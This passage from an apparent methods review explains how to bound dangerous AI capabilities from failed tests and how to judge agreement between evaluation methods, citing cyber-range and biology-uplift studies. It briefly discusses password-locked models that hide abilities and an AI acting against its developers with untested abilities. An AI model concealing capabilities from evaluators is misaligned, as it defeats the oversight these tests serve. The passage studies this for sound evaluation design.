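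In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to sets of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If none of them produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be 0.14%, or about one in 700. Kaur concludes that test sets of this size are large enough for common harms but far too small for very rare ones.

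### Testing for absence below a stated rate

In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the zero-success calculation into a formal test. The evaluator first chooses a success rate that would matter for the decision, say 1%. The starting hypothesis is that the model reaches this rate, and the evaluator may claim that the capability is absent only if the results would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. An ordinary significance test instead starts from the hypothesis that there is no effect, so a study that is too small will usually seem to support absence.

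They also describe a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the results after every attempt. When the capability really is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with an error rate of at most about 5% in either direction. A test of fixed size needs 628 attempts and tolerates up to two successes. The sequential test keeps a running ratio:

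ratio = probability of the results at a 1% rate / probability of the results at a 0.1% rate

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator stops when the ratio falls below 1/19, accepting the lower rate, or when it exceeds 19, accepting the higher rate. Starting with 326 failures in a row is enough to stop. One success cancels about 254 failures. A model with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 410 attempts on average, a third fewer than the fixed test.

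"Absent" therefore means "below a stated rate". For the most severe hazards, an evaluator would want to investigate even one success rather than just count it.

Testing for several capabilities at once takes more attempts per capability. If a developer wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of 20 capabilities absent, it can divide the 5% by 20 and allow each test a 0.25% chance of error. The number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate then rises from 299 to 597 for each capability.

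Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, with too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### Attempts are not tasks

The formula assumes independent attempts, but repeated attempts at one task face the same obstacles. Suppose a model fails ten times at each of 20 hacking tasks. These 200 failures show that its average success rate on those 20 tasks is below 1.5%. They are much weaker evidence about hacking tasks in general, because the evaluator has sampled only 20. A model that reliably solves 14% of all such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving none of the 20.

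If attempts at one task are only partly alike, the answer lies in between. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective attempts = attempts / (1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation within tasks)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts count as about 36, and the highest rate not ruled out is 8%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate when successes are this rare.

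One obstacle can stop a model before it reaches the skill a test is meant to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and measures how far models get in attacking them. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. More attempts that got stuck in the same place would have made the failure look more certain without testing that skill.

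### Better elicitation and later versions

Even a very large number of failures puts an upper bound on the success rate only under the elicitation that the evaluator used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. With a better harness, the same model succeeded in 71% on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts. Repeating the original test thousands of times would have given a precise estimate near 5%.

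The token budget can have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. On several benchmarks, including those for hacking and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate capability more with each generation. They recommend reporting the score as a function of the budget, which would at least show whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

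Two AISI results show how a limit on tokens or time can cause failures. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, always solved five of the six longest tasks in one test set. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On Zero Energy, a better-defended range that AISI used later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per solution, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped each run after a day, at least half of the model's successes would have counted as failures.

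Testing a known reference model can show how much of a hidden ability an elicitation method recovers, but the method may recover a different share from an unknown model. The true limit of detection is therefore higher than the one the formula gives, by an unknown amount.

What a model can do can change after the test, so a failed attempt does not rule out later success. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, notes that new tools around a released model might make it dangerous. It therefore treats the argument that a model is safe because it is incapable as conservative only if the model falls short by a large margin. A model that fails at much easier versions of a task gives more reassurance than one that fails only at the last step.

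Further training also matters. Within a month of the April report, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74% to 100%, so the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly large.

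AISI says its results for the Astra models "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That floor applies to the range as AISI built it. Help Net Security reports that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that no human defenders were watching the network. So a success can also depend on conditions that would be missing elsewhere.

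### Counting completed steps

A test that gives credit for partial progress can detect a capability much earlier. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed it.

| Model | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 16 |
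| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Not given in the text |

(The interval for Opus 4.6 is two-sided, so its upper end is slightly above the 26% in the earlier table.)

Ten runs give very wide intervals. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same success rate of around 45%, a difference of at least three completed runs would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. More runs would narrow the intervals and may not be too expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per solution on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Failed runs may cost more, since they can use up the whole budget.

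Counting only completed runs would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that can't begin the attack. Counting steps gives more information. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of success at each of the 32 steps, and a run ends at the first failure. The model would complete the whole range 27% of the time, so ten runs would all fail about 4% of the time. It would complete between 17 and 18 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

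With ten runs, a test that counts only full completions can reliably detect a model only if the model completes each step at least about 96% of the time. A test that records the first step can detect a model that completes that step 26% of the time. These figures are illustrative because real steps differ in difficulty, but the advantage of recording the first step should be large for any long task.

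With partial credit, a model without the hazardous ability may still score points by completing the easy steps at the start. The limit of blank is then no longer zero, and the evaluator has to measure it by running weak models. AISI's runs of GPT-4o, a much older model, could partly serve this purpose. Progress on early steps also doesn't show that a model could manage the later ones.

### A trial that could detect only a large effect

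Sometimes the hazard is that a model helps people do something they couldn't do alone. The evaluator then has to compare two groups of people, and the limit of detection is the smallest improvement that the comparison can reveal.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use leading language models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was success at three laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless substitutes. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%).

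The trial was large enough to detect the rise the team expected, from 18.8% to 40.4%. But the tasks proved much harder than planned, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the models had more than tripled the success rate, to about 22%. Hong and colleagues give slightly more favourable figures. They calculate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success (a rise to about 17%) and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling (a rise to about 12%). Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take roughly 280 people in each group.

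The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result therefore rules out a very large increase in those novices' success rate from using those models, but not a doubling or a reduction of about three quarters.

Partial progress was again more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 monitored steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step than of the group without. These comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the language models helped people get further. In a separate analysis that pooled the success rates of all five tasks, the estimated benefit was a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest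 benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial isn't conclusive.

The users also limited what the trial could detect. They had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. More skilled users or newer models might produce a larger effect.

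### Can an evaluation set an upper limit on capability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt, tool or training method that nobody tried. They know of no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. They add that a model that lacks one part of a dangerous skill might learn it from information in its prompt.

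This seems to contradict Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who hold that evaluators can test for absence, but the two papers concern different quantities:

| Quantity | Can failed attempts limit it? |
|---|---|
| Success rate under the evaluator's procedure | Yes, with enough independent attempts |
| Highest success rate under any procedure | No, because the evaluator has not sampled the untried procedures |

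Three thousand failures could show that the success rate under the evaluator's procedure is below 0.1% without establishing the highest possible rate. Both positions are therefore correct, but they answer different questions. A safety decision usually depends on what a realistic attacker could achieve, which is a question between those two.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle answer that narrower question if they were better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Developers have some advantages because they can remove a model's refusals and train it directly on the hazardous task, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current evaluations meet the condition, especially against well-resourced states. They see no similar solution for an AI system that acts against its developers'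 wishes, because the system might use abilities that no human tester had found.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on some measure of risk, for particular models in a particular deployment setting. Fixing the setting makes the claim more manageable than one about every possible use, but the evaluator still has to argue that the elicitation was at least as good as any likely to occur in that setting.

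A positive control can support this argument. Kaur proposes to run the same red-team campaign on a model known to have the capability, to see how often it finds it. (A red team is a group that tries to make a system misbehave.) The weight of a negative result is then:

change in the odds of the capability = (1 − detection rate when present) / (1 − false-alarm rate when absent)

If the campaign detects the capability in 90% of cases when it is present, with 10% false alarms when it is absent, a negative result makes the odds of the capability nine times lower. If it detects the capability in only 50% of cases, with no false alarms, a negative result halves the odds. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial when each prompt builds on the previous answers, even if it contains a hundred prompts. If the unknown model hides its ability better than the reference model does, a negative result lowers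 the odds by less than the formula gives.

### When a finite test can support a general claim

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) examine mathematically when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They reach opposite conclusions for two kinds of claim.

A finite test is enough to support a claim about average performance on tasks drawn at random from a known source, regardless of the model's internals. If the claim covers several sources, such as different kinds of network, the number of tests may have to grow in proportion to the number of sources. When the sources overlap enough, one set of tests can cover many of them, so the required number grows much more slowly.

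To support a claim about every possible input, tests would have to distinguish a perfect model from one with rare errors. Wu and colleagues show that a model's errors can be concentrated on a few inputs that the evaluator never tries. No practical number of tests can make this distinction unless some known structure connects the model's answers.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a model that fails on all but a few inputs, such as a password-locked model. If a single 40-bit password unlocks an ability, a million random guesses have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, because there are about 1.1 trillion possible passwords. Claims such as "the model cannot do this under any prompt" therefore need evidence beyond failed prompts. Evaluators can also test such a model by retraining it, which Wu and colleagues' framework excludes.

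### How late might a test notice a dangerous model?

Developers test one model after another, so the delay between models crossing a danger threshold and a test detecting it also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never detect a level the model hasn't reached, so the estimate is either right or too low.

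How often the tests miss a crossing depends on their sensitivity, which Bova and colleagues allow to vary along the scale. If it is the same everywhere, the formula is simple:

probability of missing the crossing = e^(−sensitivity × distance above the threshold)

The tests miss every crossing when the model is exactly at the threshold. To have a 95% chance of being detected, the model has to be past the threshold by about 3 divided by the sensitivity, the same 3 as in the rule of three. The estimated danger level is too low by 1 divided by the sensitivity on average, as long as the model is well above the bottom of the scale.

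The distance can be converted into time if we know how fast models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Suppose each doubling is one unit on the danger scale and the tests have a sensitivity of 1. Models would then have to be three doublings past the threshold before the tests detected it with 95% probability, which would take about 14 months. With a sensitivity of 3, it would take less than five months.

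These sensitivities are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real ones is difficult. Dangers also may not fit on a single scale. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for dangers near the estimated level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. If developers build only the first kind, a rapidly improving model could pass beyond all of them before anyone has a test for the more severe dangers.

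### How to report a negative result

The statement that a model "showed no dangerous capability" doesn't give readers enough information to interpret the result. The report should also state what the model attempted, how many times and under what conditions, any partial progress it made, what success rates the failures rule out, and how the same procedure performed on a model known to have the capability.

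Suppose a model fails five times at each of 60 tasks drawn at random from a larger collection. For a claim about similar tasks, the evaluator should count 60 trials, each with five attempts, instead of 300 independent ones. The result could then read:

"In November 2026, version 2 of the model was tested on 60 randomly chosen network-attack tasks, with its refusals removed and five attempts per task of up to 100 million tokens each. It solved none of the tasks and completed at most 4 of 20 steps on any of them. With 95% confidence, it would solve fewer than 5% of similar tasks under these conditions. The same procedure recovered 90% of a known hidden ability in a reference model, but the result does not cover better elicitation, new tools or later versions."

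## When do two evaluation methods agree?

Long agent runs and trials with human participants are expensive, so evaluators look for cheaper substitutes, such as a judge instead of a panel of experts. Laboratories have the same choice when a new assay could replace an established one. They run a method-comparison study, in which they measure the same samples with both methods and compare the results. Since both methods have errors, the study shows whether one could replace the other, not which is right.

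### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Many studies that compare two methods report a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 when the two sets of results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Bland and Altman (1986) called this use of correlation misleading and proposed an alternative in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. The systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found their alternative in 85% of agreement studies.

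One problem is that correlation ignores constant differences. Suppose a new test reads ten points higher than the old one throughout, and the action threshold is 50 on both:

| Model | Old test | New test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 32 | Below on both |
| B | 37 | 47 | Below on both |
| C | 43 | 53 | Below on the old, above on the new |
| D | 48 | 58 | Below on the old, above on the new |
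| E | 66 | 76 | Above on both |

The correlation is 1, yet the two tests classify every model within ten points below the threshold differently.

Correlation also rises with the spread of the models. If two methods differ only through independent random errors of equal size, then:

r = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

If each method has an error SD of 5 points, the correlation (r) between their scores is 0.94 for a varied set of models whose true scores have an SD of 20. It falls to 0.50 for a set of similar models whose true scores have an SD of 5, even though the methods are just as accurate. A team could raise the correlation just by adding a few very weak models to the comparison.

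### The limits of agreement

In Bland and Altman's method, the team calculates two numbers for each model: the difference between its two scores and their average. It plots the differences against the averages, then reports the mean difference and a range around it:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between the limits. In the example with random errors, the differences have an SD of 7.1 points, so the limits are −13.9 and +13.9 for both the varied and the similar models. In the ten-point example, both limits are 10 because the difference is always 10 points. The team could fix that disagreement by subtracting 10 from every new score, but no correction removes random scatter.

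The horizontal axis shows the average of the two scores because using only one of them would create a false trend. If that one score were too high by chance, the error would move the point to the right and also change the difference.

### Differences that grow with the score

The formula assumes that the differences have the same mean and SD over the whole range, but a judge might be generous to weak answers and strict with strong ones. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* shows how easily correlation can miss this pattern. In its first example, two raters differ by a negligible amount and their rank correlation is 0.93. In a modified version, the difference changes direction between low and high values, and the correlation is 0.94.

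On a Bland-Altman plot, such a pattern appears as a slope. But the points also slope if one method is simply noisier, because *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* points out that unequal variances are enough to produce a trend. Regression can help to tell these cases apart by fitting a line:

new score = a + b × old score

In the line new score = a + b × old score, a is a constant difference between the methods, and b differs from 1 if the gap grows or shrinks with the score. Ordinary regression assumes that the old scores contain no error. If they do contain error, the fitted line is too flat. For example, if true scores have an SD of 10 and both methods have an error SD of 5, ordinary regression gives b = 0.8 even when the methods agree on average.

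Deming regression allows for error in both methods. It needs λ, the error variance of the new method divided by that of the old, which the team can estimate from repeat runs. If Vₙ and Vₒ are the variances of the new and old scores and C is their covariance:

b = (Vₙ − λVₒ + √((Vₙ − λVₒ)² + 4λC²)) / 2C

In the example, both variances are 125, the covariance is 100 and λ is 1, so b is correctly 1. Passing-Bablok regression instead calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes their median, with a small correction. It doesn't require normally distributed errors, and a few outliers hardly affect it. Either method can convert a threshold from the old test to the new one. If a = 5 and b = 0.8, a threshold of 50 becomes 45, although individual models will still scatter around the line.

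### Agreement on pass or fail

For pass/fail results, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that pass. Here are two invented comparisons of 100 models each:

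| | Half of the models pass | Few models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods pass the model | 45 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 85 |
| Only the old method passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the new method passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower kappa partly reflects real disagreement, because when few models pass, a model that passes under one method passes under the other only half the time. But a kappa from an ordinary benchmark shouldn't be applied to a hazardous-capability test that hardly any model passes. Reporting all four counts (both pass, both fail, only the first passes, only the second passes) avoids this problem.

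On a scale with several levels, weighted kappa counts ratings that are close to each other as partial agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge and a panel of experts gave the same mark on a five-level scale in 66.7% of cases. The weighted kappa was still 0.84, because almost all the other marks were one level apart.

### Each method must first agree with itself

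Two methods can't agree better than their own repeatability allows:

smallest possible SD of the differences = √(SD of old method² + SD of new method²)

The repeated agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified had a median SD of 1.5 points. Two methods with that SD would have limits of agreement of at least ±4.2 points, even if their long-run averages were identical. If a comparison gives limits of ±5 points, most of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, and averaging more runs would reduce it more than redesigning the new test would. Bland and Altman linked their analysis to repeatability for this reason, so a comparison should include at least two runs of each method.

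### Judges against people

The same calculations apply when a judge replaces human graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges and nine people scored 300 answers. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with three blind reviewers on each of 45 solutions to German law problems. *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel, 2024) compared a judge with experts from a chip manufacturer on answers about its products, and includes a Bland-Altman plot, which is rare in such studies.

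| Judge | Scale | Correlation with people | Judge minus people, on average | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B (Tiwari) | 0–100 | 0.28 | +23.0 | About −24 to 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Tiwari) | 0–100 | 0.34 | +9.5 | About −33 to 52 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (*BenGER*) | 0–100 | 0.76 | −0.01 | About −27 to 27 |
| Judge in RAGElo | 0–2 | 0.59 (ranks) | +0.12 | −1.17 to 1.41 |

(Only the last row's limits are published. The others are rough estimates from the published confidence intervals or average errors, and assume roughly normal differences.)

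Tiwari's judges would be poor substitutes for people even with their average excess subtracted, because the limits would still be about ±47 and ±43 points. Both judges were very consistent, giving identical scores in all three repeats for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers. The nine people also agreed closely with one another (the average correlation between two of them was 0.97), so human inconsistency doesn't explain the gap. However, these judges have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current leading models.

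The *BenGER* judge had almost no average bias, but it typically differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points. Such differences matter most at the pass mark, which is 50 of 100 raw points, or 4 on the 18-point German grading scale. Kappa for pass or fail was 0.60, so if about half of the solutions passed, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on about one in five.

The judge seems about as good as one more human reviewer. The highest and lowest of the three human reviews of a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so a fourth reviewer would be expected to differ from the average of the other three by about 13 points. However, one reviewer isn't precise enough to decide cases near the pass mark.

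Nagl and colleagues also found lower agreement on solutions written by language models, where the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for human-written ones. In a formal test of whether the judge could replace a reviewer, it passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and against none on model-written ones. The samples were small, but evaluators mostly need judges for text written by models, so they should test judges on such text.

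In the RAGElo study, the limits cover nearly two thirds of the range of possible differences on a scale from 0 to 2, so a judge's score for a single answer does little to predict an expert's score. Because only three scores are possible, a table of how often each pair of scores occurred would be more informative than the limits. Rackauckas and colleagues concluded that the judge was still useful for ranking systems if used with caution.

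### Correlation first, then kappa

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, screened 54 judges in two steps, using 1,994 answers that three people had each scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. The second checked each judge's kappa with the people against the kappas between the people, and 27 judges passed. Han and colleagues explain the need for both steps with a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Such a judge could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

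The second step tests whether a judge resembles a person. A judge passes if its average kappa is less than one SD below the average kappa between people, but that SD comes from three pairs of people. If the three pairs happened to have similar kappas, the SD would be small and a good judge could fail over a trivial difference. The rule is also the same however the scores will be used.

A low correlation can also be misleading. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge was within one point of the average of 16 experts in most cases, on a 1-to-5 scale. But nearly all scores were close to the maximum, which left little to rank, and the average rank correlation between two experts was only 0.158. The judge correlated better with the experts' average than the experts did with one another, but this isn't strong evidence that it was better than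 an expert. Averaging 16 experts' scores removes much of the noise in individual scores, which makes the average easier to match.

How well LLM judges match people also depends on the application. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared a judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks.

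### A cheap test in place of specialists or a trial

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had clinical specialists and several language models compare pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which AI tool was best, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking correlated negatively with that of the specialists (Kendall's tau was −0.20, where 1 means identical order and −1 reversed order). Even when several models were combined, the average correlation was −0.07. The models might have been good enough for picking the best tool, but not for ranking all of them.

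There seems to be no published method comparison between an automated test and a trial with human participants. One difficulty is that the two measure different things. An automated biology test might measure the share of questions that a model answers, while the trial of novices by Hong and colleagues measured the share of participants who completed laboratory tasks, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless. A team could use regression to predict the trial result from the test score, but it would need trials of many models because each trial provides only one data point.

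The trial's own error would also limit the agreement. The trial had 77 people using language models, so a success rate of around 20% would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Even an automated test that predicted the true rate perfectly would have limits of agreement with the trial of about ±9 points.

### Seven models scoring the same texts

Replacing one judge with another also changes the method. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models from different companies scored 1,946 transcripts of managers answering financial analysts' questions. The models received identical instructions for 13 measures, each with its own scale, such as −1 to +1 for sentiment.

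The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52, but it was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. On average, differences between texts that were consistent across models accounted for 34% of the variance in scores. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32% from models responding differently to particular texts. In one case, two models detected the same discussion of tariffs, but one scored its political risk at 0.75 and the other at 0.00.

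More precise instructions didn't guarantee agreement. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a measure that only required counting specific items, such as names and dates, and dividing by the number of words. The models counted very different numbers of items and often got the length of the text badly wrong. Using the true word count raised the correlation to 0.47, so such arithmetic is better left to an ordinary program.

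Averaging the seven models helped more with ranks than with levels. By the conventional standard of 0.80, the average ranked texts reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but its level was reliable on only five. The difference comes from the models' general strictness:

reliability of ranks = text variance / (text variance + remaining variance / 7)

reliability of levels = text variance / (text variance + (strictness variance + remaining variance) / 7)

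Strictness does not affect the ranking, but if a team replaces some of the seven models, the average may rise or fall while the pass mark stays the same.

Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models from late 2025 and found that newer, more capable ones disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. Close agreement also doesn't show that the models are right. The models' average sentiment score correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words, although that measure may be the worse of the two.

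### Fixing the acceptable limits in advance

The limits of agreement describe how far apart two methods are, but people have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, says researchers should set the acceptable limits beforehand, based on clinical significance. For an AI evaluation, this means starting with the decision that depends on the score and how much error it can tolerate. Requiring a method only to agree with people as closely as they agree with one another is a weaker standard, as the law grades show.

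The published limits are estimates, so their uncertainty also has to fit within the allowance. Suppose a team accepts differences of up to 5 points. It compares two tests on 20 models and finds a mean difference of 1 point and an SD of 1.5:

upper limit = 1 + 1.96 × 1.5 = 3.9 points

This looks acceptable, but the 95% confidence interval for that limit extends to 5.2. If 40 models had given the same results, the interval would extend only to 4.8, and the new test would pass. Few teams can test 40 models, but a team comparing two graders can use hundreds of stored outputs. The sample should include many cases near the threshold, and the team should set aside fresh cases to check any correction it makes.

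Rank agreement is enough when nobody uses the size of the score, for example when a developer picks the best of several prompts or decides which outputs an expert should read first. Rank agreement is also easier to achieve for whole systems than for single answers, because averaging over many answers removes much of the scatter. When Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 systems with five other judges, the rank correlations with the original judge were 0.92 to 0.97. But the systems' average scores ranged from about 38 to 69 points, so these correlations don't show that the judges could reliably order two systems of nearly equal quality.

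When a dangerous-capability test has an action threshold, a replacement test needs to agree with it on score levels as well as on the ranking of models. If the two tests agree only on the ranking, the developer can't keep the old threshold unchanged. It has to convert the threshold by regression and then run both tests on models that score close to it.

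## How precise must a score be near a decision threshold?

The acceptable error depends on the decision. If a developer will add safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a hacking test, an error of 5 points hardly matters for a model that scores 10%, but it could change the decision for one that scores 47%. Medical tests have the same problem at the values that separate one diagnosis from another. *Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, a set of recommendations for medical laboratories, stresses that laboratories should know their uncertainty at those values.

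### Where laboratories get their error goals

In 2014, specialists met in Milan to agree on how laboratories should decide how much error to allow. In the resulting consensus statement, Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015), in *Defining analytical performance specifications*, describe three approaches:

- Effect on outcomes: the laboratory works out how errors of a given size would affect patients. It can study patients directly, or simulate how many of them would get the wrong diagnosis or treatment.
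- Biological variation: the laboratory keeps the assay's noise small compared with the natural variation of the substance in the body.
- State of the art: the laboratory aims for the best performance that is technically achievable, or for what a certain share of laboratories achieve.

They prefer the first two where good data exist. One test can also have several goals. For blood glucose, they suggest simulations for critical care and patient studies for home testing by people with type 1 diabetes.

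The effect of measurement error on patient care is hard to establish, so laboratories more often base their error goals on biological variation, according to *Internal quality control*. In *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry*, only the goals for glucose and cholesterol are based on patient outcomes. The minimum goals are 3% for glucose, 0.40% for sodium and 14.9% for triglycerides (blood fats). The sodium goal is strict because the body keeps sodium almost constant, so even a small error could hide a real change.

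The state-of-the-art approach is the easiest to transfer to AI. For example, evaluators could require that a test's SD between runs be no larger than 1.5 points, the median SD in the repeated runs of SWE-Bench-Verified. But Sandberg and colleagues warn that what is achievable may have no relation to what is needed.

Biological variation, such as the fluctuating concentration of a substance in a patient's blood, has no real counterpart in AI, because an unchanged model under fixed conditions has one true success rate. Evaluators could instead compare the noise in scores with the differences between models, as Anand does when calculating reliability. This comparison shows how well a test ranks a particular group of models, but not whether it can place one model above or below a threshold.

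The outcome approach could work in its indirect form, in which a team calculates how often errors of a given size lead to the wrong decision and then chooses the largest error it can accept. This requires a decision threshold on the same scale as the score.

### Total allowable error

Many laboratories combine systematic and random error in one figure:

total error = |bias| + 1.65 × SD

The laboratory compares the assay's total error with a total allowable error fixed in advance. If a glucose assay has a bias of 3% and an SD of 4%, its total error is 9.6% (3% + 1.65 × 4%), just within a total allowable error of 10%.

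Suppose an AI evaluation score can be off by at most 10 points and still be acceptable. With 100 independent tasks and a score near 50%, the standard deviation is 5 points, and random error accounts for 8.2 of the 10 points, which leaves 1.8 for bias. With 1,080 tasks, random error accounts for 2.5 points and leaves 7.5.

The formula can let a very precise test pass with a large bias that its users should have corrected. Oosterhuis, in *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*, lists total error among the issues the Milan conference left unresolved. Goals can also be too strict. *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns that newer data on biological variation may lead to goals that no method on the market can meet.

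### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose the action threshold is a true score of 50%. A team wants to distinguish a model at the threshold from one that is 5 points below it, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. It needs:

tasks = (1.645 × (√(0.50 × 0.50) + √(0.45 × 0.55)) / 0.05)² ≈ 1,080

The team would report "below the threshold" if the score were under 47.5%. A model with a true score of 50% would score below this cutoff one time in twenty, and a model with a true score of 45% would score above it one time in twenty.

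| Independent tasks | Standard error at 50% (points) | Difference the test can resolve (points) | Score needed to report "below 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 22 | Under 38.4% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16 | Under 41.8% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 8 | Under 45.9% |
| 1,080 | 1.5 | 5 | Under 47.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 3 | Under 48.5% |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Few agent evaluations have even 1,000 tasks, so most are too small to settle anything but easy cases. For example, a model with a true score of 30% would score under 41.8% on a 100-task test more than 99% of the time. A team could therefore start with a small test and write more tasks only if the result is close, as long as it allows for the extra chance of error from testing twice.

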